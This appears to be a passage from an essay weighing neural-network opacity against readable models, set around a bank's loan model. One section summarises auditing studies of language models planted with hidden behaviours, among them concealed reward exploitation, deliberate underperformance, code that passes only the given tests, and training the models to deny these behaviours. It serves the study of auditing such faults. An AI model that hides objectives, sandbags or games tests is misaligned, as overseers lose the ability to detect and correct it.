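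People found the Fisher vector model's fault by eye and needed a program to find the network's, but the faults were too different to show that the network was harder to audit. A tag is a small object in one corner, whereas padding is a vague strip along the edge that is easy to mistake for background. A padding fault might have been just as hard to find in the Fisher vector model. The comparison does show that access to software can matter more than access to the model, since the same people found the padding in the same heatmaps only after a program had sorted them.

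### Language models with hidden behaviours

Language models can be tested with an auditing game, in which teams search a model for a fault that the organisers have planted. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) mention two such games from 2025 in *AuditBench*. In the first, Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in how its training rewarded it, and to conceal this objective. Three of the four teams found the objective. This shows that people can find such an objective, but with only four teams, the result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 20% and 99%. In the second game, run by Taylor and colleagues, questioning the models was not enough to identify the ones that deliberately underperformed.

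A team can't play the same game twice, because it knows the answer after the first time. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, as the investigator. They planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, another language model. These included flattering the user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic.

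The researchers trained four models to show each behaviour, 56 in total. They taught the behaviour with either example conversations or 40,000 invented documents describing a model that behaves this way, then used either a weaker or a stronger method to train the model not to confess. The investigator could write up to 25,000 tokens before it had to submit ten guesses, and another language model judged whether any of them was right. The researchers ran this test 16 times for every combination of model and tools.

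With ordinary conversation alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. These are some of the results when it also had one extra tool:

| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with a helper | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Continuing an answer that someone else has begun, with a helper | 51.6% |
| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

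The first three tools use only the model's inputs and outputs. They make the model produce text in an unusual format, which may contain information it has learned to withhold in conversation. The helper is another language model that writes many varied prompts. Without the helper, the three tools brought no improvement, because the investigator used them badly or not at all.

Tools that used the model's internals did worse than the best of these. They included sparse autoencoders, two kinds of steering, and "activation oracles", language models trained to describe another model's activations in words. On the models trained on documents with the weaker method of concealment, the internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On the models with stronger concealment, they lowered it by 3 to 4 percentage points.

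Tools that examine a model's internals could make some individual behaviours much easier to find. One model was sceptical about AI regulation only when someone mentioned specific laws. The investigator found this in 1 of 16 runs by conversation alone, in 8 with a sparse autoencoder and in 14 with an activation oracle. However, two of the tools that used only inputs and outputs each succeeded in 15 runs.

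The internal tools sometimes revealed the right evidence, but the investigator didn't use it. One planted behaviour was to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing code that passes only the given tests. The autoencoder showed features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the investigator went on to ask general questions about puzzles and code. Models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the investigator wasted effort on these false leads.

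For this investigator and these tools, questioning a model in clever ways worked better than looking inside it. A stronger investigator, or a human engineer who knows what a sparse autoencoder can and can't show, might get more out of the internal tools, so the results don't show that the models' internals contain less evidence than their answers. They suggest, however, that readable features alone are not enough to make a model easy to audit.

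The benchmark can't measure how often the investigator would raise a false alarm, because every model in it has a planted fault. Allowing ten guesses is also lenient. Someone with the list of 14 behaviours could name ten at random and be right 71% of the time. The investigator had to think of the possibilities itself, so it was much less likely to be right by chance, but an auditor who gave a bank ten suspected faults for every real one would not be very useful.

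### Planted faults and faults that remain

A planted fault can be easier to find than a natural one. Having the model continue raw text worked especially well on the models trained on documents, succeeding 86.6% of the time under the weaker method of concealment. These models had been trained on thousands of documents about their own fault, so it isn't surprising that they produced similar ones when given a text to continue. A fault that arises by accident would not come with 40,000 documents describing it. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that this kind of narrow training changes a small and readable part of a network, whereas natural faults may be more spread out.

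Planted faults can also be harder to find than accidental ones. Sheshadri and colleagues trained their models to deny the behaviour, whereas nothing in the pneumonia models hid the effect of asthma. On the models trained on example conversations and given the stronger training against confession, no tool beat ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 points. Testing auditors on a model that resists questioning may be right for a developer who fears that a language model is deceptive, but a bank would learn little from it about whether its auditors would notice an accidental fault.

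Finding one fault also gives little indication of how many are left. Software engineers estimate this by planting several faults and seeing what share of them the auditors find. The accuracy of the estimate depends on how closely the planted faults resemble natural ones. Suppose auditors find eight of ten planted faults in a loan model, along with four that nobody planted. If natural faults are as easy to find as planted ones, those four are about 80% of the natural faults, so there were five and one remains. If natural faults are only half as easy to find, the auditors found 40% of them, so there were ten and six remain.

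Clean models raise a similar problem, because an assessor can never be sure that they are clean. Llama already had quirks before Sheshadri and colleagues trained it, so an auditor could report a real problem that the benchmark would count as a wrong guess. An assessor should therefore check each apparent false alarm before counting it against the auditor, for example by editing inputs as Lapuschkin and colleagues did with the tags.

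### The same fault in two models

None of these projects gave the same fault to a neural network and an equally accurate model of another kind and compared how well people could find it. The pneumonia project came close by accident, since the rules, the logistic regression and probably the networks all learned the asthma pattern. But Caruana and colleagues don't describe searching the networks for it, so we can't tell how long a search would have taken. Lapuschkin and colleagues examined two accurate models with the same method, but the models had different faults. Sheshadri and colleagues tested only neural networks.

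A bank could run the missing experiment with its Sunday loans. It would train a network and an additive model on the same altered records, then check that they are about equally accurate and that switching an application to Sunday lowers the predicted risk by a similar amount in both. It would then give each model to a separate group of auditors. With about 100 auditors per model, the standard error of the difference between the groups' success rates would be at most about 7 percentage points.

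The choice of fault could decide the result. The additive model has a curve for the day of the week, so its auditors would probably see the Sunday effect within minutes. The network's auditors could find it almost as quickly if they had a program that varies one input at a time. A fault that affects only young applicants who ask for large loans on a Sunday would be much harder to find this way. But an additive model with terms for at most two variables can represent such a fault only roughly, so the bank would need a tree ensemble to compare the network with another model that can learn the fault fully.

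The bank should therefore plant several kinds of fault in different copies of the models and report the results for each kind separately. Both groups should also have the same software for querying their model.

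## Deciding how much opacity should count

Suppose the bank's auditors find the Sunday fault within an hour in the additive model and only after a week in the network. The bank then knows how much more opaque the network is for finding that fault, but it still has to decide whether a week of auditing is enough reason to give up the network. People argued about this long before anyone ran such tests, and some of the most influential arguments were anecdotes and slogans.

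### Dewdney's unreadable table

In a 1997 book about bad science, the computer scientist A. K. Dewdney complained that a trained network is an "opaque, unreadable table" with no scientific value. A reviewer in American Scientist thought Dewdney showed his expertise most clearly when criticizing neural networks and the claim that they are miniature brains. The technology writer Roger Bridgman replied to Dewdney that an unreadable table is still worth having if a useful machine can read it.

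Dewdney and Bridgman were answering different questions. A network could forecast rain accurately without teaching meteorologists anything about clouds, which would support Dewdney, and farmers would still want the forecasts, which would support Bridgman. A bank needs both accurate predictions and some insight into them, because it has to tell rejected applicants something about the reasons.

Dewdney's complaint that a network is a table no scientist can read applies equally to 400 boosted trees. Raschka, in *Why do some people hate neural networks/deep learning*, considers a network no more of a black box than a random forest or a kernel support vector machine (which classifies a case by comparing it with selected training examples). He adds that people in the biosciences tend to prefer decision trees because they can follow the steps.

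### The network that was supposed to detect tanks

A popular story has done a lot to encourage the belief that neural networks are uniquely mysterious. In a typical version, the US Army trains a network on photographs of forests, half of which contain hidden tanks. The network classifies every photograph held back from training correctly, but does no better than chance on a new set. Someone then notices that the photographer took all the tank pictures on cloudy days and all the others on sunny days, so the network has learned to recognise the weather.

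The writer Gwern collected dozens of versions in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* and concluded that the experiment probably never happened. The versions disagree about the decade, the country, the number of photographs and whether the tanks were real or plywood. Some swap the sunny and cloudy days. In one, the network detects the angle of the shadows, because the photographer took the tank pictures in the morning. In another, a laboratory had developed the two films differently. One person remembered hearing the story told about pigeons in 1984. None of the versions can be traced to a report of the experiment.

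Many versions resemble one that the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a well-known critic of AI research, published in 1992. He called it a "legend" in an article with Stuart Dreyfus, but not in a book published the same year. *Detecting Tanks*, an earlier search for the source, found a plausible data set but rejected it because the 1992 version ruled out any connection.

The story may have started as a question at a conference. In 2013, the computer scientist Edward Fredkin recalled attending a talk, about fifty years earlier, on a network that detected tanks in pictures. He said he had suggested that it had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones, but he did not say that anyone had checked. Gwern suspects that the talk was about work by Laveen Kanal and colleagues, who looked for tanks in aerial photographs in the early 1960s. Their early studies describe a processing step that removes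 overall brightness, so Fredkin was probably wrong about their system. The Army then classified the final reports, so the researchers could not publish results that might have stopped the rumour. This account is plausible, but it depends on one man's memory and a guess about which talk he attended.

Many people who told the story drew a conclusion about opacity. Fraser (1998) concedes that the story might be apocryphal, but says this doesn't matter because a trained network with more than a few dozen neurons is "virtually impossible to analyze". A computer science textbook puts the limit at 10 to 20 neurons. Both limits are far too low, at least for networks that do simple tasks. For example, Nanda and colleagues worked out what most of the 512 hidden units in their clock network compute.

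Even if the story were true, it would be weak evidence that networks are harder to interpret than other models. Fernando Pereira pointed out in an online discussion in 1994 that any model trained on bad data, including a decision tree, can go wrong in this way. A tree given the average brightness of each photograph could separate the two sets with a single test. Anyone who read that test would see the fault at once. This is a real advantage of the tree, but it comes from having brightness as a named input variable. The people in the story find the fault by looking at the photographs, and they would have found it the same way with any kind of model.

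A similar story concerns a network that distinguished wolves from dogs by detecting snow. The classifier was real, but its makers trained it badly on purpose to test whether people would notice the problem when shown explanations of its outputs. Almost all of them did. Some later accounts present the flaw as an accident.

Gwern accepts that biased data sets are a real problem but thinks the tank story exaggerates it. One example is a support vector machine whose accuracy at recognising cars fell from 57% on one collection of photographs to 36% on another, a large drop that still left it far from useless. Gwern also argues that current image networks are unlikely to rely on overall brightness, partly because developers routinely brighten and darken the training images. That may be true, but networks could still rely on other cues. Lapuschkin and colleagues found two such cues, a source tag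 and blue padding, in a single well-known data set, so there is no need for an invented example. A Nautilus article on whether AI is permanently inscrutable uses a real case, the pneumonia project.

### "Giant inscrutable matrices"

People debating the dangers of advanced AI often call neural networks "giant inscrutable matrices". The best-known user of the phrase is Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could destroy humanity. "Giant" describes the networks' size and "matrices" describes how they are stored, while "inscrutable" is a judgement about what people can learn about them. The storage format is weak evidence of opacity, because programmers can also write linear models and decision trees as matrices. The disputed part is the judgement, which 1a3orn argued against in an essay.

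*Reading Made-Up Minds* compares editing a network, without retraining it, to patching a compiled program, a file of machine instructions that few people can read directly but engineers can alter with the right tools. The essay acknowledges that much of this editing is clumsy. Still, "inscrutable" suggests the difficulty is permanent, and the tools have changed a good deal since Dewdney wrote.

### How the public weighs accuracy against interpretability

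Ploug (2021) argues that health care needs a public policy that balances society's interest in high performance against its interest in transparency. Such a policy would depend partly on what the public wants. In *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*, Nussberger, Luo and colleagues (2022) surveyed 2,475 people without expertise in AI. In the earlier studies, participants rated how important it was that an AI's decisions could be explained in non-technical terms, from 1 ("not at all important") to 5 ("extremely important"). In the last two, they instead moved a slider between an AI that was completely accurate but not at all explainable and one that was completely explainable but not at all accurate.

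| Participants | What they judged | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 170, US | 20 uses of AI | Median of 4 |
| 258, representative of the US | The same uses | Average of 3.70 |
| 246, representative of the UK | The same uses | Average of 3.68 |
| 84, US | Five uses, with stakes and scarcity varied | 0.85 higher for high stakes, 0.49 higher for scarce resources |
| 261, representative of the US | AI that is right 60%, 70%, 80% or 90% of the time | Average of at least 3.72 at each level |
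| 112, US | Accuracy against explainability | 0.36 towards accuracy |
| 1,344, representative of the US | Accuracy against explainability | 0.32 towards accuracy |

In the first study, the median was 5 for an AI that reviews parole cases and 2 for one that organises pictures. It made no significant difference whether the AI took the decision or only advised a person.

More surprisingly, high stakes and scarce resources made people in the slider studies more willing to give up explanations for accuracy, even though these conditions had also made people care more about explanations. Both results are possible because someone waiting for a vaccine has more reason than usual to want both an explanation and the right decision, but their reason to want the right decision may increase more.

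The preference for accuracy was fairly weak. Answers in both slider studies had a standard deviation of about 1.4, calculated from the published statistics, so the average answer was only about a quarter of a standard deviation from indifference. The effect of stakes was extremely small in the larger study, where each person saw only one combination of stakes and scarcity. Nussberger and colleagues acknowledge that their instructions may have favoured accuracy by defining it in terms of making fewer mistakes.

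A bank would also rarely face the choice that the slider offers, which includes an AI that is "not at all accurate" and that nobody would want, however clear it was. In the bank's own comparison, the additive model was 0.3 points less accurate than the network, and the slider studies can't show whether the bank's customers would accept that loss.

Citizens' juries, in which members of the public hear and discuss evidence before answering, came to a similar view. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision making* reports that citizens may value explanations less in health care than elsewhere, and less than professionals often assume. Jurors who favoured accuracy mentioned the effect of decisions on people's lives and the efficiency of services. Those who favoured explanations said that explanations could show people how to improve their prospects and help humans find and correct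 bias. These reasons fit a job application better than a scan for a stroke, because a rejected applicant can train for the next vacancy, while a patient mainly needs a correct diagnosis.

People in charge can also use complexity as an excuse. Nussberger and colleagues describe a plan for distributing Covid-19 vaccines that put administrators ahead of front-line health workers. Officials blamed a "very complex algorithm", but it was a fairly simple formula written by hand. An organisation that calls its model opaque should therefore have to say to whom it is opaque and for which question.

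### How well people understand human decisions

If a bank rejects its network because people can't follow it, a loan officer may have to make the decisions instead. People tend to assume they understand another person's judgement fairly well. In *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence*, Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge tested this assumption in five experiments with 2,699 people. They found that people resist medical AI partly because algorithms seem like black boxes, and partly because they overestimate how well they understand human doctors' decisions.

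Such an illusion is easy to produce. Someone who has watched a doctor examine a mole may feel sure they know how the doctor recognises cancer, until they have to write down the steps. They might mention colour and shape, but probably couldn't say which colours and shapes matter or how the doctor weighs them.

A poster on the same project, Cadario (2020), gives average ratings on a seven-point scale:

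| | Human provider | AI provider |
|---|---|---|
| Felt understanding, no intervention | 5.31 | 4.20 |
| Felt understanding, after the intervention | 5.79 | 5.71 |
| Intention to use, no intervention | 5.18 | 4.61 |
| Intention to use, after the intervention | 5.32 | 5.31 |

The intervention, which was meant to improve people's understanding of how the decision is made, almost eliminated both gaps. This is encouraging for a hospital that wants patients to accept an accurate system. But the ratings measure only how well people feel they understand, which was a poor guide to real understanding in the heatmap experiment by Baer and colleagues. An intervention that raises only the feeling of understanding could persuade patients to use a bad system as easily as a good one.

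The illusion makes people overrate how transparent doctors are, so it weakens the argument that a human decision is always the more transparent choice. Zerilli and colleagues go further, arguing that critics often hold machines to a higher standard than people. A loan officer can give reasons for a decision, and nobody asks for a record of which neurons fired. If that kind of explanation is enough for a loan officer, it could be enough for a neural network too.

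One reply is that an officer's reasons do more than describe how a decision was made, because the bank can question the officer about them, expect them to guide later decisions and hold the officer responsible. A post-hoc explanation of a network may have no bearing on its later outputs. Lipton warned, though, that people's stated reasons may not describe how they decided either.

The network is easier to test than an officer. The bank can rerun 10,000 past applications with only the applicant's sex changed and count the decisions that differ. It can't do this with an officer, who would get tired, remember earlier cases and soon guess the purpose of the test. But a fault in the network affects every application. If 50 officers share 100,000 applications equally and one of them is biased, the bias affects only about 2,000. This justifies testing the network more thoroughly than any single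 officer, even if the network is no more opaque.

### Whether high-stakes decisions require readable models

Rudin argues that banks, courts and hospitals should not use a black box with a post-hoc explanation when they could use a readable model. Much of her case depends on the claim that the readable model is usually as accurate as the black box, and the benchmarks on tabular data largely support this.

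Her other argument is about fidelity. An explanation that always agreed with the black box would make the black box unnecessary. An explanation that agrees 90% of the time is wrong about one case in ten, and the reader usually can't tell which. This is a strong objection to surrogate models, but it has less force against an exact answer to a narrower question. If a program finds that a $3,000 increase in income would have reversed a rejection, the bank can confirm it by running the network once more.

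The philosopher Alex London argues that in medicine validated accuracy should matter more than explanation. Doctors already prescribe drugs that trials have shown to work, even when nobody fully knows how they work. If that is acceptable, it is hard to see why a diagnostic network with equally good evidence should also have to be explainable. Some critics of interpretability go further and call the demand for it a "lethal prejudice", because patients could die if hospitals refuse the more accurate system.

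The comparison with drugs also shows where this argument is weak. Nussberger and colleagues note that a drug with an unknown mechanism can have dangerous side effects in combination with others. Similarly, a network that diagnoses patients may be tested alone but then feed its results to another system that rations treatment. The argument also depends on what "validated" means. The pneumonia networks did well on held-out records but would have been dangerous in use. A trial in which the model decided who went home would have exposed the problem, but patients would have died.

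Hatherley and his co-authors at Monash University defend interpretability by the critics' own standard, benefit to patients. They argue that a doctor has to interpret a system's output before it can help anyone. A less accurate system could therefore lead to better decisions if doctors can understand it. Suppose a black box is right in 90% of cases, and doctors accept all its outputs because they can't tell which are wrong. A readable model is right in 88%. If doctors correct a third of its errors (4 points) and wrongly overrule it in 1% of cases, the final decisions are right in 91%.

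A readable model could also lead doctors to make worse decisions. In the apartment-price experiments, people who saw a model's weights were often worse at correcting its bad prediction. A hospital therefore has to measure how well doctors do with each system, instead of only testing the systems on their own or assuming that readability helps.

*The Allure of Simplicity* compares three responses to opacity in medicine. A hospital can add post-hoc explanations, trust a system because it has been reliable, or choose a model designed to be readable. The paper considers the third most promising, because opacity matters when it prevents doctors from judging whether a model will work on new patients or from combining its output well with their own judgement. A hospital can test for both problems. If a network stays accurate at five other hospitals and doctors decide well with its help, most of the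 objection to its opacity disappears.

*On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* reviews the whole debate and separates systems that act alone from those that assist a doctor. It finds the case against autonomous black boxes compelling, but doesn't extend it to every medical AI that lacks an explanation. The distinction seems sensible as long as the doctor can catch mistakes, which is unlikely if they approve 200 outputs an hour.

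### What European law requires

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation has applied since 2018. When a company makes a significant decision about someone by purely automated means, the person is entitled to "meaningful information about the logic involved". In most such cases, they can also ask for a human to intervene and can contest the decision. An introductory passage of the regulation mentions a right to an explanation of the particular decision, but such passages aren't binding by themselves, and lawyers have argued for years about how much explanation the binding articles require.

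The EU's AI Act places further duties on systems that it classes as high-risk, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. Under Article 13, providers must make such a system transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret its output and use that output properly. Article 86 gives people affected by certain decisions a right to a clear explanation of the role the system played and the main elements of the decision. This right applies even when a person makes the final decision based on the system's output. These articles matter to a lender only once the Act's rules for high-risk systems begin to apply, which is later than for many of its other rules.

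None of these provisions singles out neural networks. A bank that replaces its network with a linear model must still give applicants the same information. The provisions require information that a particular person can use, but they don't require the model itself to be simple enough to read. Under the law, too, opacity therefore depends on who is trying to understand the model and which question they want answered. Giving an applicant all 20,000 weights of a network would disclose the whole model, but the applicant would learn nothing from them. The twelve weights of a linear model might not be much more useful, given how badly people did with such weights in experiments.

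An applicant could learn more from a statement such as "we would have approved a loan of 15,000 instead of 20,000". A program can often find a change that would have led to approval, whether or not the model is readable. Readable models still make compliance easier to check, because an official can compare the bank's explanation with the model.

### The dispute over advanced AI

Some people consider interpretability more urgent for advanced language models than for the models banks use, because a language model may respond differently when its input looks like a test. A loan model gives the same output whether or not someone is testing it.

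In his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued that researchers need to understand what happens inside AI systems before those systems become overwhelmingly powerful. He hoped for something like a brain scan that would reveal a tendency to deceive. The same year, Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott criticized attempts to explain networks by tracing their mechanisms. They argued that years of this work had produced little of practical use and that such complex systems may have no description short enough for people to grasp. They preferred to start from large-scale patterns in a model's activations.

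The evidence gives some support to both. The audits by Sheshadri and colleagues and Google DeepMind's comparison with probes fit the complaint about practical use. But Gao and colleagues predicted an unseen failure from a circuit, and Amodei hopes to do this on a much larger scale.

They disagree more about the method than the goal. A detector for deception needs examples for testing, but not a complete account of the network. Both approaches then face the problem that deception planted for testing may differ from deception that arises naturally. Until someone solves this, a developer would be unwise to rely on any internal detector alone, and would also need to limit what the model can do if the detector fails.

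### A procedure for deciding

The first step is to write down what the explanation is for, since "we need to understand the model" could mean any of these:

| Purpose | Could testing serve instead? |
|---|---|
| Telling an applicant what to change | Yes. A program can search for a change and rerun the model to confirm it |
| Checking whether the model treats women worse | Mostly. The auditor can use past applications and change one input at a time |
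| Finding faults that nobody has thought of | Only partly, because someone has to think of each test |
| Repairing a known failure | Sometimes. More training examples may fix it without anyone learning the cause |
| Showing that a model behaves well when nobody is watching | Not if the model can recognise a test |
| Learning how the world works | No. A readable model may not be enough either |

For each purpose, the bank should next ask whether tests could give it the answer it needs. If so, it should run them, because a successful test is usually stronger evidence than a clear explanation. Otherwise, it has a reason to want a readable model or a way of looking inside the network, and it should use planted faults to check that the chosen method works.

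The stakes then determine how much evidence is enough. If a model passes *n* independent tests without a failure, its true failure rate is, with 95% confidence, below about

3/*n*.

The bank needs about 3,000 tests without a failure to show that fewer than 1 in 1,000 cases fail. It would need about 30 million to show that fewer than 1 in 10 million fail, and all of them would have to resemble the cases the model will handle in use. 300 tests might be plenty for a model that recommends films. But if a single failure could cause a disaster, no realistic number of tests is enough, and the developer has to find other evidence or make the disaster impossible some other way.

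When a readable model is less accurate than a network, the bank can compare the cost of the extra errors with the expected cost of missed faults. Suppose the additive model makes 300 more errors a year than the network, at 1,000 dollars each, or 300,000 dollars in total. Suppose also that a serious hidden fault would cost 10 million dollars, and that in a test with planted faults, auditors found 90% of them in the additive model and 60% in the network. If either model has a 20% chance of such a fault in a given year, the chance that a fault exists and auditors miss it is 2% for the additive model and 8% for the network. That 6-point difference raises the network's expected loss by 600,000 dollars a year, so the bank should choose the additive model. If the chance of a fault is only 5%, the difference falls to 1.5 points, or 150,000 dollars, and the network is the better choice.

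The chance of a fault is the least certain number in this calculation, and the bank may have little more than past audits to estimate it from. The bank can still work out the chance at which the answer changes, here 10%, and check whether its own models have had serious faults more often than that. The calculation also includes only the bank's losses. If most of the harm from a fault would fall on applicants, the bank or a regulator has to add that harm too.
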